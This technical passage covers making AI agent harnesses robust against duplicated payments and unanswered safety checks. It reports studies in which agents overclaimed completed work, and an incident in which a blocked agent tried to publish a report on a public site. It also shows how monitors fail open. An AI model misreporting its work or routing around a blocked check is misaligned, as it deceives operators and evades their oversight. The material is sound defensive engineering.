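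LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, divides a job into nodes. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, an interrupted job resumes at the beginning of the node where it stopped, not at the same line of code. Everything in that node runs again except operations that the developer wrapped as "tasks" and that finished before the interruption. In its strictest mode, LangGraph saves all progress before the next step begins. The saved progress shows which step comes next, but not whether a payment inside that step has already gone out, so the developer still needs an intent record.

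*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks by interrupting jobs and keeping a count of their effects outside the framework. When a LangGraph job paused for human approval and then resumed, it reused its saved results correctly. But when Khan killed the process, the resumed job repeated a finished task whose result was already on disk. According to CrewAI's documentation, a job restored from a checkpoint won't repeat completed work, but Khan found that it did. CrewAI's own data looked the same as after a single run, so only the outside count revealed the duplicate. pydantic-graph refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step, which prevented duplicates but left the job unfinished. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* at least states that an interrupted step runs again from the beginning.

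Khan tested the versions current in July 2026. Some of LangGraph's faults had appeared in one release and disappeared in a later one, so a team should test the exact version it runs and repeat the tests after each upgrade.

Khan also had two processes resume the same LangGraph job after a single human approval, and the approved action happened twice in all ten repetitions. An action can also be duplicated when two workers restart and both find an invoice marked "sending". This is harmless if both send the payment service the same key. Without a shared key, a worker should claim the record in the shared database before acting, in a single operation that fails if another worker has already claimed it. Khan's repair for LangGraph works this way, letting one process through and refusing the others.

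### Holding irreversible actions until the task is settled

An intent record protects one action at a time, but a task often takes several. An agent might email a supplier that the money is on its way before the payment fails. One remedy is to delay irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer between the agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that classifies the tool's effects. If an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails a confirmation, Atomix makes the bookings immediately because they can be reversed at a cost. It holds the email, which is irreversible, and reports to the agent that the email is queued.

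When the agent finishes, Atomix closes the list of effects to new entries. It then waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive, runs any final check the developer added, and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings, as a saga would, and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether emails would still go out when a task failed, running 100 trials for each of five causes of failure. Atomix let out none of the 500 emails, while a system that relied only on compensation let out 400. Two older techniques also let none out but needed more code for each tool. In a separate test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that it should have sent. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of 500 emails escaped. The protection therefore depends on classifying tools correctly, and people often disagree about how reversible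 a tool is.

Delaying an action also doesn't remove the uncertainty about its outcome. When Atomix sends the delayed email, the mail server may still fail to respond. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the second can fail after Atomix has carried out the first. And sometimes the agent can't delay an action, for example when it needs a payment's confirmation number for its next step. Atomix can also filter out repeated actions after a crash, but Mohammadi and colleagues checked this only with unit tests, which test pieces of code separately.

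*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outgoing actions in a similar queue. After a crash, unsent actions stay in the queue. The system resends an action it had already sent only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Without that evidence, it fails closed and marks the task for an audit or compensation.

### The acceptance test

Before an agent handles real money, the team should test the harness against a fake payment service that keeps its own list of payments. The tester counts the entries in that list and ignores the agent's report. The framework's own state isn't reliable evidence either, as CrewAI's correct-looking data showed.

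| Fault | How to inject it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stop at each point in the crash table, kill the process and restart it | One payment |
| Lost request | Drop the request before the service sees it | One payment |
| Lost reply | Make the payment, then drop the reply | One payment |
| Late request | Deliver the request after the harness has timed out and repeated it | One payment |
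| Doubled request | Deliver the same request twice | One payment |
| Reworded retry | Call the tool again with a different payment reference | One payment |
| Expired key | Keep the service silent until the key expires | No further requests, and a hold |
| Failed save | Make the database refuse the intent record | No payment, and an alert |

The expected results assume that the service accepts idempotency keys. If it doesn't, a hold also counts as a pass for every fault that leaves the outcome unknown, and doubled requests will produce duplicates that the harness can't prevent.

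The tester should kill the process, because raising an error inside the program can produce a different result. In one of Khan's tests, LangGraph kept a finished task's result after an error but repeated the task after the process died. The tester should also control when the process dies. Khan had the program signal that it had reached a certain point and killed it there, which makes each result repeatable. In another test, Khan stopped the job after every operation that saved progress.

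The tester also has to confirm that each fault occurred. In Xu's first round, the records didn't show whether the replies had been lost or only delayed. Xu left those trials out of the results and ran a new set in which the fault injector logged what it did.

Xu's keys included a hash of the request's content, so rewording a request would change its key. Xu's trials couldn't have revealed this problem because they replayed saved model responses, and a retry never had new wording. The table therefore has a separate row for reworded retries.

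Counting duplicates isn't enough, because a harness that never sends anything will have none. The team should also count omissions and holds, and include ordinary payments without faults, all of which should go through. Because a fake service behaves exactly as its author expects, the team should also check how the real provider handles keys by sending one key twice in the provider's test environment, then again with a changed amount.

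A crash test that produces no duplicates only puts an upper limit on the duplicate rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no duplicates in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a limit of about 3/n, so after 300 trials without a duplicate, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If 10,000 payments a year run into such faults, that still allows for up to about 100 duplicates a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a duplicate.

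This calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two platforms, but all of the trials drew on the same 24 cases, and Xu cautions against treating the repetitions as separate evidence. Killing the harness 300 times at the same line of code mostly tests that one line. It is better to vary the crash points, tools and wordings across trials.

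## Resolving an unknown outcome: check, wait, repeat with the same key, or ask a person

When the payment for the 4,000-euro invoice times out, the harness can query the payment service, wait, resend the request with its original idempotency key, or ask a person. It will often need several of these, and the order matters because a harness that pays again too early can't take the second payment back.

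### When a second request is justified

Liu and colleagues set out a rule for retries that allows a second request under either of two conditions:

- A valid key protects the request. It must be the original key, sent with the original details, and the service must still honour it.
- No other payment is possible. In every situation that fits the evidence, the first request has ended without paying the supplier and can't pay later.

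Suppose the harness queries the service and finds no payment. The first request may have ended without doing anything, it may still be in a queue, or the service may have paid without updating its list yet. The result of each decision depends on which of these is true:

| Decision | The request never runs | The request is still in a queue | The service has paid, but its list is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
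| Repeat with the original key | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| Repeat with a new key or none | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |
| Hold | No payment until someone acts | One payment | One payment |
| Mark the invoice as paid | No payment, and nobody looks into it | One payment | One payment |

Only repeating the request with the original key leads to one payment in every column. Without that key, the empty list doesn't justify paying again, because the list would be empty in all three cases. The harness needs information about the request itself, such as confirmation that the service has permanently rejected or cancelled it. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, one kind of query provides this by reading the state of the original operation, which distinguishes a request that ended without effect from one that is still running.

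The rule ignores the consequences of repeating an action or leaving it undone, so it suits the invoice better than a page to an on-call engineer. The harness should repeat the page despite the rule.

### Checking before repeating

Li's sandbox benchmark, LIMBO, shows how well checking works for recent models. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies, some of them run in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). A hidden ledger recorded every effect, so the grading did not depend on what the agents reported.

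The results depended heavily on whether a query right after the fault could reveal what had happened:

| Fault | What an immediate query can show | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | The completed action | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the action succeeded | The completed action | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit, after 90 seconds | Nothing yet | 56% | About 70% |
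| Redelivery | The duplicate, but the agent has no reason to look | 74% | 75% |

(The ninth model completed only part of the experiment, so Li left it out of the pooled figures.)

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always queried the service first, which doesn't help while the request is still on its way. When the first request committed late, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate, at 25% of episodes, while the other five frontier models ranged from 46% to 72%. When the first request had never run, the agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and caused a duplicate in 0.6%, so they weren't avoiding duplicates by giving up.

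These rates may be optimistic, because every task ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that a query can resolve. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%. Adding such a sentence to an agent's instructions takes almost no effort, but an operator shouldn't rely on it.

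The harness can also do the checking. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a wrapper that pauses after an ambiguous error and runs a task-specific check. If the check returns "true", the action has happened and the wrapper reports success. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If it returns "unknown", the wrapper pauses and checks again. For an invoice record, the check compares the invoice number and the amount, because a record can exist and still be incomplete.

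At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in a task that activated a customer account and sent a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in a task that recorded an invoice. But the comparison favored the wrapper, because the agent without it was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment also used only one small model, two simulated tasks and 25 runs per setting.

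Li built a similar wrapper and tested it on four models that were free to check for themselves. It made almost no difference to three frontier models. For the weakest of the four, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once rose from 59% to 62%.

*Verified Tool Calls* separately compared checking alone with checking and then repeating the call. Checking alone succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper, which also repeats, and produced slightly fewer duplicates. The difference is too small to rank the two, but it doesn't support making the retry automatic.

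The wrapper also wrongly reports a failure if it runs out of attempts while the result is still unknown. A model that receives "failure" may well pay the invoice again. Builders should have the wrapper return "unknown" and leave the payment on hold instead.

Checking is less useful when an action stops halfway. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task with and without a fault, and measured recovery only in cases where the agent could do the task without the fault. In four multi-step workflows, agents that checked before retrying recovered in 75% of cases after a lost acknowledgement, compared with 43% for agents that retried blindly. When the fault interrupted the action itself, agents that checked recovered in 26% of cases, and those that retried blindly never recovered.

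All of those recoveries came from one workflow, a cloud deployment. The check showed that the new version was already in place, so the agent could skip that step and switch the traffic over. But in a software repository, the interrupted action had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no tool for removing it. The researchers added the checking method after seeing their main results, and four workflows are a small sample. Still, the payment tool that transfers money and then updates the books could fail in the same way. A query may show that the supplier has the money, but the harness needs a separate way to correct the books.

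### When an out-of-date list is worse than none

In Li's sandbox, agents could not look up posts on one social platform. After faults in which the action took effect at least partly, frontier models created duplicates in 13% of episodes on that platform, compared with 28% for writes they could look up in an up-to-date list and 31% for writes whose list lagged behind. On the platform without a list, the agents asked a human operator in 87% of these episodes. When they had a list, they usually checked it and often repeated the write if it showed nothing.

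The 13% comes from a single platform and depends on an operator who always knew the true outcome, so it may not hold elsewhere. A narrower comparison, limited to episodes where only the reply was lost and the agent checked before repeating, isolates the effect of the lag. Duplicates occurred in 13.4% of these episodes when the list lagged and 0.8% when it was up to date.

Some agents waited before repeating a late write, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute and then repeated it caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a lagging list and waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. In the mail service, a late email went out 90 seconds after the agent's request and could take another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. A search was therefore not reliable until 210 seconds after the request, and an agent that had waited two minutes could easily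 search too early.

When Li removed the information about lag from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in matched episodes. The operator should record the lag in each tool's contract. The harness should calculate when a query becomes reliable, because the models often got this wrong even when they had the information.

### How long to wait

Li also tested the waiting method described earlier. The harness assumes a limit on how long a request can stay in progress, then waits that long plus the list's lag before querying the service.

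In one version of the experiment, the original request always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay was heavy-tailed, meaning that very long delays were fairly common. It ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. The times below are simulated minutes per episode, averaged over four models:

| Policy | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Time | Exactly once, heavy-tailed delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
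| Agent decides alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys accepted on every write, harness attaches them | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

With the 90-second delay, a two-minute wait worked almost every time, slightly better than keys, and added about one minute. With the heavy-tailed delay, an hour's wait still left duplicates in 16% of episodes. A hypothetical policy given the exact time each request would take effect reached 99%, at an average of 19.5 minutes. The exact percentages depend on the delays that Li chose.

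An hour's wait would probably not be enough for the invoice either. In the earlier example of 100 timed-out payments, 50 never ran and 10 went through late. In Li's heavy-tailed test, 82% of the delays were shorter than an hour. At that rate, about two of the ten late payments would still not have gone through after an hour. If the harness then found no payment, the chance of it still going through would be about 2 in 52, or 4%, which is more than twice the 1.7% threshold.

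Some payment systems have a known time limit. The ECB gives a maximum execution time of 10 seconds for instant euro transfers, with intermediate deadlines of 5, 7 and 9 seconds since October 2025. *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates*, from the banking software company Mambu, explains that if the clearing system between the two banks has no response after 7 seconds, it automatically sends both banks a negative confirmation. The paying bank should have a final answer within 9 seconds. If it hears nothing within the time limit, it can send a status inquiry about the original transfer, according to Oracle's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*.

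If the invoice agent pays by instant transfer, the paying bank should therefore know the result well before the harness's thirty-second timeout. But the banks' limit doesn't cover time the request spends in the payment service's queue, so the operator needs a limit that runs from the agent's request to the transfer.

### Repeating with the same key

In Li's original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of write that were unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. Li then changed the services so that all eleven did. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% in episodes with late commits, and from 74% to 7% in episodes with redeliveries.

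The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left out the key or changed it. After late commits, agents repeated a write with its original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. In 56 other cases the first request had carried no key, and 68% of those ended with a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries duplicated the action. A harness that attaches and saves the key itself, as described for the intent record, prevents both mistakes.

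Repeating a request with the same key is safe only if the service honours the key. Sah and colleagues first tested two commercial models with keys that most of the services ignored, and the agents recovered from lost acknowledgements in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for blind retries. When all twelve workflows honoured keys, recovery rose to 97% with no duplicates. In most of the remaining failures, the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

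A small change in wording can also affect whether a model uses the right key. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request, its original key, a second key that offered no protection, and a full explanation of how the service handled keys. When the prompt called the second key a "candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11 and left the request unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", Luna used the original in 39 of 40.

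The pattern held with three new phrasings of each description (27 of 120 against 113 of 120). Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly in all 40 decisions regardless of wording. The test used four artificial tasks, allowed one decision each and switched off the models' reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake in practice, but it does show why the harness shouldn't ask a model to pick a key from its context, where keys from other requests may also appear.

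The choice of model matters much less when a query can't determine the outcome. Li found that the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates for faults that a query could resolve. For late commits and redeliveries, the model accounted for only 8% and the tool contract for 81%. The production harnesses also made little difference. Their duplicate rates were between 27% and 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal harness running the same models.

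Even a hypothetical safety layer that could detect requests still in progress achieved exactly-once results in only 87% of episodes under the original contracts. Most of its duplicates came from redelivered requests without keys. The hidden client retries described earlier achieved exactly-once results in only 50% of episodes. An operator choosing between a better model and a payment service that accepts keys should normally start with the service.

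### Asking a person

Agents often don't ask for help when they should, and a safety feature can make this worse. Li tested a guard in the harness. The guard attached keys where the service accepted them, queried the service before an identical retry, and blocked retries it couldn't check. It also told the model when an outcome was unknown, and told it that the guard would check before any identical retry.

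The guard helped the weakest of the four models it was tested on, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, raising its exactly-once success from 59% to 76%. But it made results worse on late commits with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which asked the operator in only 3% of these episodes, down from 12% without the guard, and more often checked and retried. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the guard's query couldn't detect a request in progress any better than the model's own could. A harness should tell the model that the outcome is unknown without suggesting that the next check will reveal it.

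Li's results also make asking a person look more reliable than it would be in practice. The simulated operator could see what had happened, replied after 15 simulated minutes, and always answered truthfully when available. A real employee who opens the same payment list as the agent learns nothing new. As with a railway reset, the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the record that caused the hold. Unlike the agent, the employee can phone the provider, ask it to cancel the original request, or check the company's bank statement.

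The services were simulated too, although Li modelled them on real ones. All the models ran through one gateway with default settings, and the tasks came from only twelve templates. So the exact percentages may not apply to a particular company's agent, but the reason that checking fails for late commits doesn't depend on the simulation.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a planning program could help models choose between querying, waiting, retrying, compensating and handing over. The program tracked every state that fitted the evidence and recommended the next action. Two small models received the same evidence with and without this advice. In both conditions, a safety layer blocked any action that would cause a new duplicate or other violation in any state that fitted the evidence. A task counted as certified only if it was complete in all of those states and no pending request could undo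 it.

With the planner's advice, the models completed and certified 30 of 58 tasks, compared with 9 without it. The safety layer blocked 123 unsafe proposals, down from 317. The models handed over four tasks with advice and none without it.

This is encouraging, but the planner had information that real systems lack. Zhu and colleagues gave it a list of every possible outcome of each request, including delays and the results of later attempts. They had also used the same families of tasks during development. In a separate comparison without language models, the planner and three simpler policies, one of which followed fixed rules, each certified 28 of 37 cases. The planner took about 9.5 seconds of computing time to make all its choices, compared with 0.14 seconds for the fixed rules. The experiment didn't test whether advice from fixed rules would help the models just as much, but a builder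 can reasonably start with rules.

No policy could confirm that an action had completed when the service offered no query or when the effect might arrive only after the deadline. In one such case the action had succeeded, but the program had no way to prove it. The harness should hold a payment whose outcome it can't confirm, even though the payment may have gone through.

Zhu and colleagues also list what a handover should contain. For the invoice, the person needs the original request and its key, the evidence so far, the remaining possibilities and the steps waiting for the payment. They also need to know which actions they may take next and how much time is left. A message with only the words "payment failed" would be wrong and could lead them to pay again.

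### Why the agent's report is not enough

A hold works only if someone hears about it, and the agent's final report is an unreliable way to tell them. Li's agents marked the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. The report form had a space for operations with an uncertain outcome, but in 80% of these episodes the agent marked the task as completed and left that space empty.

Many of these agents had no sign that anything had gone wrong, but other studies have found false reports even when the agent had the evidence. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. Of these reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or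 didn't mention the gap.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the claims it studied overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that all tasks were complete after a database migration that left out some required indexes. Neither study involved timeouts, but both suggest that better evidence alone won't make an agent's reports accurate.

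The harness should therefore use its own saved records to generate the part of the report that covers payments, emails and other writes. If any outcome is unknown, it shouldn't let the agent mark the task as completed. These steps won't reveal a redelivery that looked like a success, so the company still needs to compare its payments with its bank statement.

### When to stop checking and hold

The following order suits a payment or any other write whose duplicates are expensive:

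1. Save the outcome as unknown. Block any new payment of the same invoice and any step that depends on it, and let unrelated work continue.
2. If the first request carried a key that the service honours, send the saved request again with that key, at increasing intervals, until the service gives a final answer. Stop before the key expires.
3. If there was no key, or if repeating the request brings no final answer, query the service about the request itself or search for the invoice number. If the payment is there, save it as succeeded. If the service confirms that it has rejected or cancelled the request for good, save it as failed. A new payment is then safe.
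4. If the query finds nothing, look up the service's maximum processing time and the lag of its records. If both are known and there is enough time before the deadline, wait for their sum, counted from the last attempt. Then query again, and pay only if there is still no payment.
5. If either figure is unknown, or the wait would run past the deadline, stop and hold the payment. More empty results can't justify paying again.
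6. Pass the hold to a named person, with the evidence and a deadline. Keep querying in the background, because the payment may still appear. If it does, close the hold, but don't release the payment just because a query finds nothing.

If a duplicate would do little harm, the cost comparison can replace steps 4 and 5. For example, the harness can repeat a small card charge after one query returns nothing, as long as it limits the number of repeats.

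Suppose the harness sends the invoice payment without a key at 10:00 and gets a timeout thirty seconds later. If the service documents a processing limit of ten minutes and a lag of two minutes, the harness queries the service immediately and again at 10:12. If neither query finds the payment, the harness sends it again. If the service documents no limit, the harness queries once and places the hold before 10:01. If the payment appears at 10:30, the harness closes the hold. Otherwise, the person responsible calls the provider before the invoice is due.

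## When the safety check itself does not answer

Before paying the 4,000-euro invoice, the harness may have to consult a safety check, which is any component that must approve an action before it runs. This could be a policy engine (a program that applies written rules), a classifier (a model that judges whether an action looks dangerous) or a manager. Suppose the harness asks a fraud classifier about the payment and gets no reply within ten seconds.

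A safety check that doesn't answer is easier to handle than a payment that times out, because the harness hasn't sent the request yet. It can fail closed by not sending it. It can also retry the classifier, since repeating the check doesn't make a payment. Some systems send the request anyway, often because of how a programmer handled an error.

### How a missing answer turns into permission

| What happens to the check | Code that fails open | Code that fails closed |
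|---|---|---|
| It doesn't answer in time | Assumes approval when the time runs out | Refuses when the time runs out |
| It crashes or is unreachable | Logs the error and carries on | Logs the error and refuses |
| Its reply is empty or unreadable | Looks for "deny", doesn't find it and carries on | Looks for "allow", doesn't find it and refuses |
| It has no rule for this tool | Finds no rule that the call breaks | Refuses any tool without a rule |
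| Something changes the call after approval | Runs the changed call | Sends the changed call back to the check |
| A human approver doesn't respond | Continues after a set time | Leaves the action undone and alerts someone |

The difference can come down to a few lines. This function looks for a reason to refuse:

```python
def may_run(call):
    try:
        reply = checker.review(call, timeout=10)
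        if reply == "deny":
            return False
    except Exception:
        log("check failed")
    return True
```

This one looks for permission:

```python
def may_run(call):
    try:
        reply = checker.review(call, timeout=10)
        return reply == "allow"
    except Exception:
        log("check failed")
        return False
```

The two functions behave identically as long as the classifier works. If it times out or returns "I can't assess this", the first function lets the payment through, while the second blocks it because it requires explicit approval from the classifier.

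The same safety check can fail closed on an error and fail open on an unexpected reply. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from STORM, a program that writes research articles. STORM asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason. If the request raises an error, STORM rejects the topic. But if a reply arrives, STORM only tests whether it starts with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

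A checking script can also fail to block an action because it crashes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an operator can attach scripts called hooks that inspect tool calls. Anthropic specifies that exit code 2 blocks the call, while any other error code lets execution continue. A Python script normally exits with code 1 when it crashes, so a bug in a hook can let through a call that the hook was meant to block. According to claude.nagdy.me, a third-party guide, versions since 2.1.295 have an `onFailure` setting that makes a failed hook block the action, but the operator has to turn it on.

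### Failing open in 40 open-source agents

Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program acts on a model's reply. For each place, one AI agent used a description that left out the code to work out what the program should guarantee. A second agent listed what the code enforced, and a third compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked each stage, in full or on a sample. The programs did not fully meet 1,697 of the 2,699 expected requirements.

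The code failed open in 146 of these gaps, about 9% of the total, by substituting a default or passing a failure on as a normal result. These cases were spread over 30 systems. The share was much larger, 57 of 130 (44%), among the gaps that Weng and colleagues call "conflicting", where the code permits exactly what the requirement forbids.

The study also counted the protections that programmers had written, which suggests an explanation. Code that tidied up replies appeared 557 times and error handling or retries 479 times, but checks that a value belonged to an allowed set or range appeared only 114 times. Continuing with a default is sensible when a model fails to summarise a conversation, but the same habit at a safety check lets the action go ahead unchecked.

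One example is an optional policy checker in Gemini CLI, which has a model judge each proposed tool call against a security policy. The model can approve the call, refuse it or refer it to the user. In the version that Weng and colleagues studied, the checker returned "allow" if the model's reply was empty or couldn't be parsed, or if the request to the model failed. If a tool had no policy, the checker judged the call against an empty one. Five of the checker's six return paths allowed the call.

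Two outer layers of Gemini CLI would have blocked the call if the checker had raised an error, but the checker turned every failure into an ordinary approval. Later versions may behave differently, but in any layered design, a check needs a separate result for "no answer", and inner layers should pass that result outwards unchanged. A single layer that has the details of the action can then determine how to proceed.

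The safety check's decision also has to reach the code that acts on it. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy engine refused a click in every test run, but the code that carried out clicks never read the refusal.

These counts show that failing open is common, but not how often it does harm. Weng and colleagues judged 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps technically exploitable, yet fixing the gap itself would have narrowed the attack in only one case and stopped it in none. However, they looked at harmful replies caused by attackers or model errors, and excluded features that are off by default. Their attack tests didn't cover outages of the checker.

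### Systems that block when the check fails

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a checker that fails closed. It checks a developer's prompts for passwords, personal data and confidential information before they reach a coding model. It blocks a prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, the connection fails or the reply contains no recognised decision. Park and colleagues argue that a leak is irreversible, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer.

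How strictly the software enforces a format can also matter. In a test on 927 prompts, PolicyGuard stopped 96.5% of those it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 3% of the harmless ones. But 93 of the classifier's replies, about 10%, weren't valid JSON, the data format it was supposed to use. The software used a more lenient parser to recover decisions from these replies. Without that parser, PolicyGuard would have blocked all 93 prompts, whatever they contained. A system with a lenient parser can still fail closed, as long as it lets a prompt through only when the reply contains a clear "allow".

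Time limits matter too. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a company can connect an outside monitoring system to review an agent's planned tool calls. When Microsoft introduced the feature, the agent assumed approval and continued if that system didn't respond within one second. Half of PolicyGuard's checks took longer than 0.67 seconds, and 5% took longer than about 2.4 seconds. Under Microsoft's rule, at least 5% of the calls PolicyGuard reviewed would have gone through unchecked. An attacker who could slow the checker down could get a call through the same way.

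Claude Code's auto mode has to make this choice constantly. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's current documentation describes what happens when the review fails:

| Problem | What Claude Code does |
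|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded, times out or can't be reached | Doesn't run the action, and the model can try again |
| The classifier's reply is unreadable | Doesn't run the action, and a retry usually works |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | Doesn't run the action, and tells the model to do other work because a retry won't help |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Asks the user, or doesn't run the action if there is no user to ask |
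| A hook changes the call after the review | Can deny the call, because the review covered a different one |

The agent can still read files and edit most files in the working directory, because these actions don't require the classifier. One exception to the blocking rule is the final report of a subagent, which is an agent that the main agent starts for part of a task. The classifier normally reviews this report, but if the classifier is unavailable, Anthropic delivers the report anyway, with a note to verify the work. Failing open is reasonable here because the subagent's individual actions have already been through the usual checks.

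In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the agent's actions. If they give no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, sometimes after a pause to delay the next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent's turn. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each action immediately and never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep proposing actions that could not run.

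Claude Code also distinguishes some failed reviews from real refusals. When the safety filter blocks the classifier's request, Claude Code tells the model that nobody has judged the action unsafe. Until version 2.1.225, it sent the same message as for a real refusal. This matters because models look for another route when something blocks them. In one incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. When a harness's check is down, the harness should tell the model to wait or do other work and apply the same restriction to every alternative route.

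A user can also switch to approving actions by hand. This keeps a check in place, but a weak one if the user approves actions without reviewing them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

### Fail or Ignore in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, has long let operators choose what happens when a safety check fails to answer. Before it saves a change, such as an instruction to start a new program, Kubernetes can send the change to an outside checker called an admission webhook. The operator sets a failure policy for each webhook. Under "Fail", Kubernetes rejects the change if the webhook returns an error or doesn't answer in time. Under "Ignore", it skips that webhook and carries on. If the webhook does answer and rejects the change, Kubernetes blocks it under either policy.

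The default is "Fail", and the default time limit is ten seconds, which the operator can raise to thirty. "Fail" suits a webhook that keeps unapproved software out of the cluster, while "Ignore" suits one that adds a label naming the team that owns a program, because someone can add the label later. The operator can also restrict a webhook to certain kinds of change or certain parts of the cluster.

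"Fail" can prevent a cluster from repairing itself. Suppose a webhook must approve every new program, and the webhook itself runs as a program in the same cluster. If the machine hosting it breaks down, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement on another machine. But the replacement also needs the webhook's approval, so Kubernetes rejects it and the webhook stays down.

Running several copies of the webhook on different machines makes this less likely. Operators can also exempt the part of the cluster where the webhook runs, so that Kubernetes can restart it without the webhook's approval. The webhook then no longer protects that part, so only a few trusted people should be able to install software there. As a last resort, an administrator can delete the webhook's configuration. This works even when every webhook has failed, because Kubernetes never sends changes to webhook configurations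 through admission webhooks.

A less obvious drawback of "Ignore" is that when the webhook recovers, it doesn't check the changes Kubernetes accepted during the outage. If an AI agent released software in that time, that software keeps running unchecked until someone scans for it. Anyone who chooses to fail open therefore needs to keep a list of all the changes that went through and check them later.

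Kubernetes can also evaluate simple rules inside its own control software, without calling a webhook. A harness can do the same with limits such as "no payment over 5,000 euros" or "payments only to suppliers on this list". These limits keep working when the fraud classifier is down, although they don't replace it.

### When an approval request expires

People fail to answer far more often than software does, for ordinary reasons such as being at lunch. Two coding agents have treated silence as a reason to continue. One is Claude Code. nocode.tech, summarising an analysis by the developer Olaf Alders, reports that version 2.1.198 changed the tool Claude Code uses to ask its user questions, so that the tool told the model to proceed if the user didn't respond within 60 seconds. Anthropic later made waiting the default again. Users can still choose a time after which the agent continues, and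 Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that this is appealing because work otherwise stops whenever the user steps away.

In the forum thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported that unanswered questions reached the agent as "Questions skipped by the user". The agent then went ahead while the questions were still open on the screen. The user hadn't skipped anything, but the agent had no way to detect that the message was false.

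Both tools were asking clarifying questions, which are less serious than requests for permission. But a question such as "Should I delete the old customer table or keep it?" both asks for clarification and requests permission. Unattended runs often handle permission requests more strictly. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI treats a rule that would ask the user as a refusal when there is no user to ask. In such runs, Claude Code also denies calls that need approval, unless the operator has provided another way to approve them.

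Suppose a manager has until five o'clock on Thursday to approve the invoice payment and doesn't respond. The harness should leave the payment unsent, record the request as expired and pass it to a deputy. "Expired" needs to be a separate status from "refused", because a colleague who saw a refusal might tell the supplier that the company disputes the invoice. Reminding the manager before the deadline is better still, since it may make the handover unnecessary.

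If the manager then clicks "approve" on Friday morning, the harness should not act on that late approval, because the deputy may already have approved the payment or the supplier's bank details may have changed. It should show the manager the current state and, if the payment is still due, ask again. Each approval should cover one exact payment, including the amount and the account. The harness should also mark the approval as used in a single database operation, so that two processes can't both act on it.

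### What to decide before the check fails

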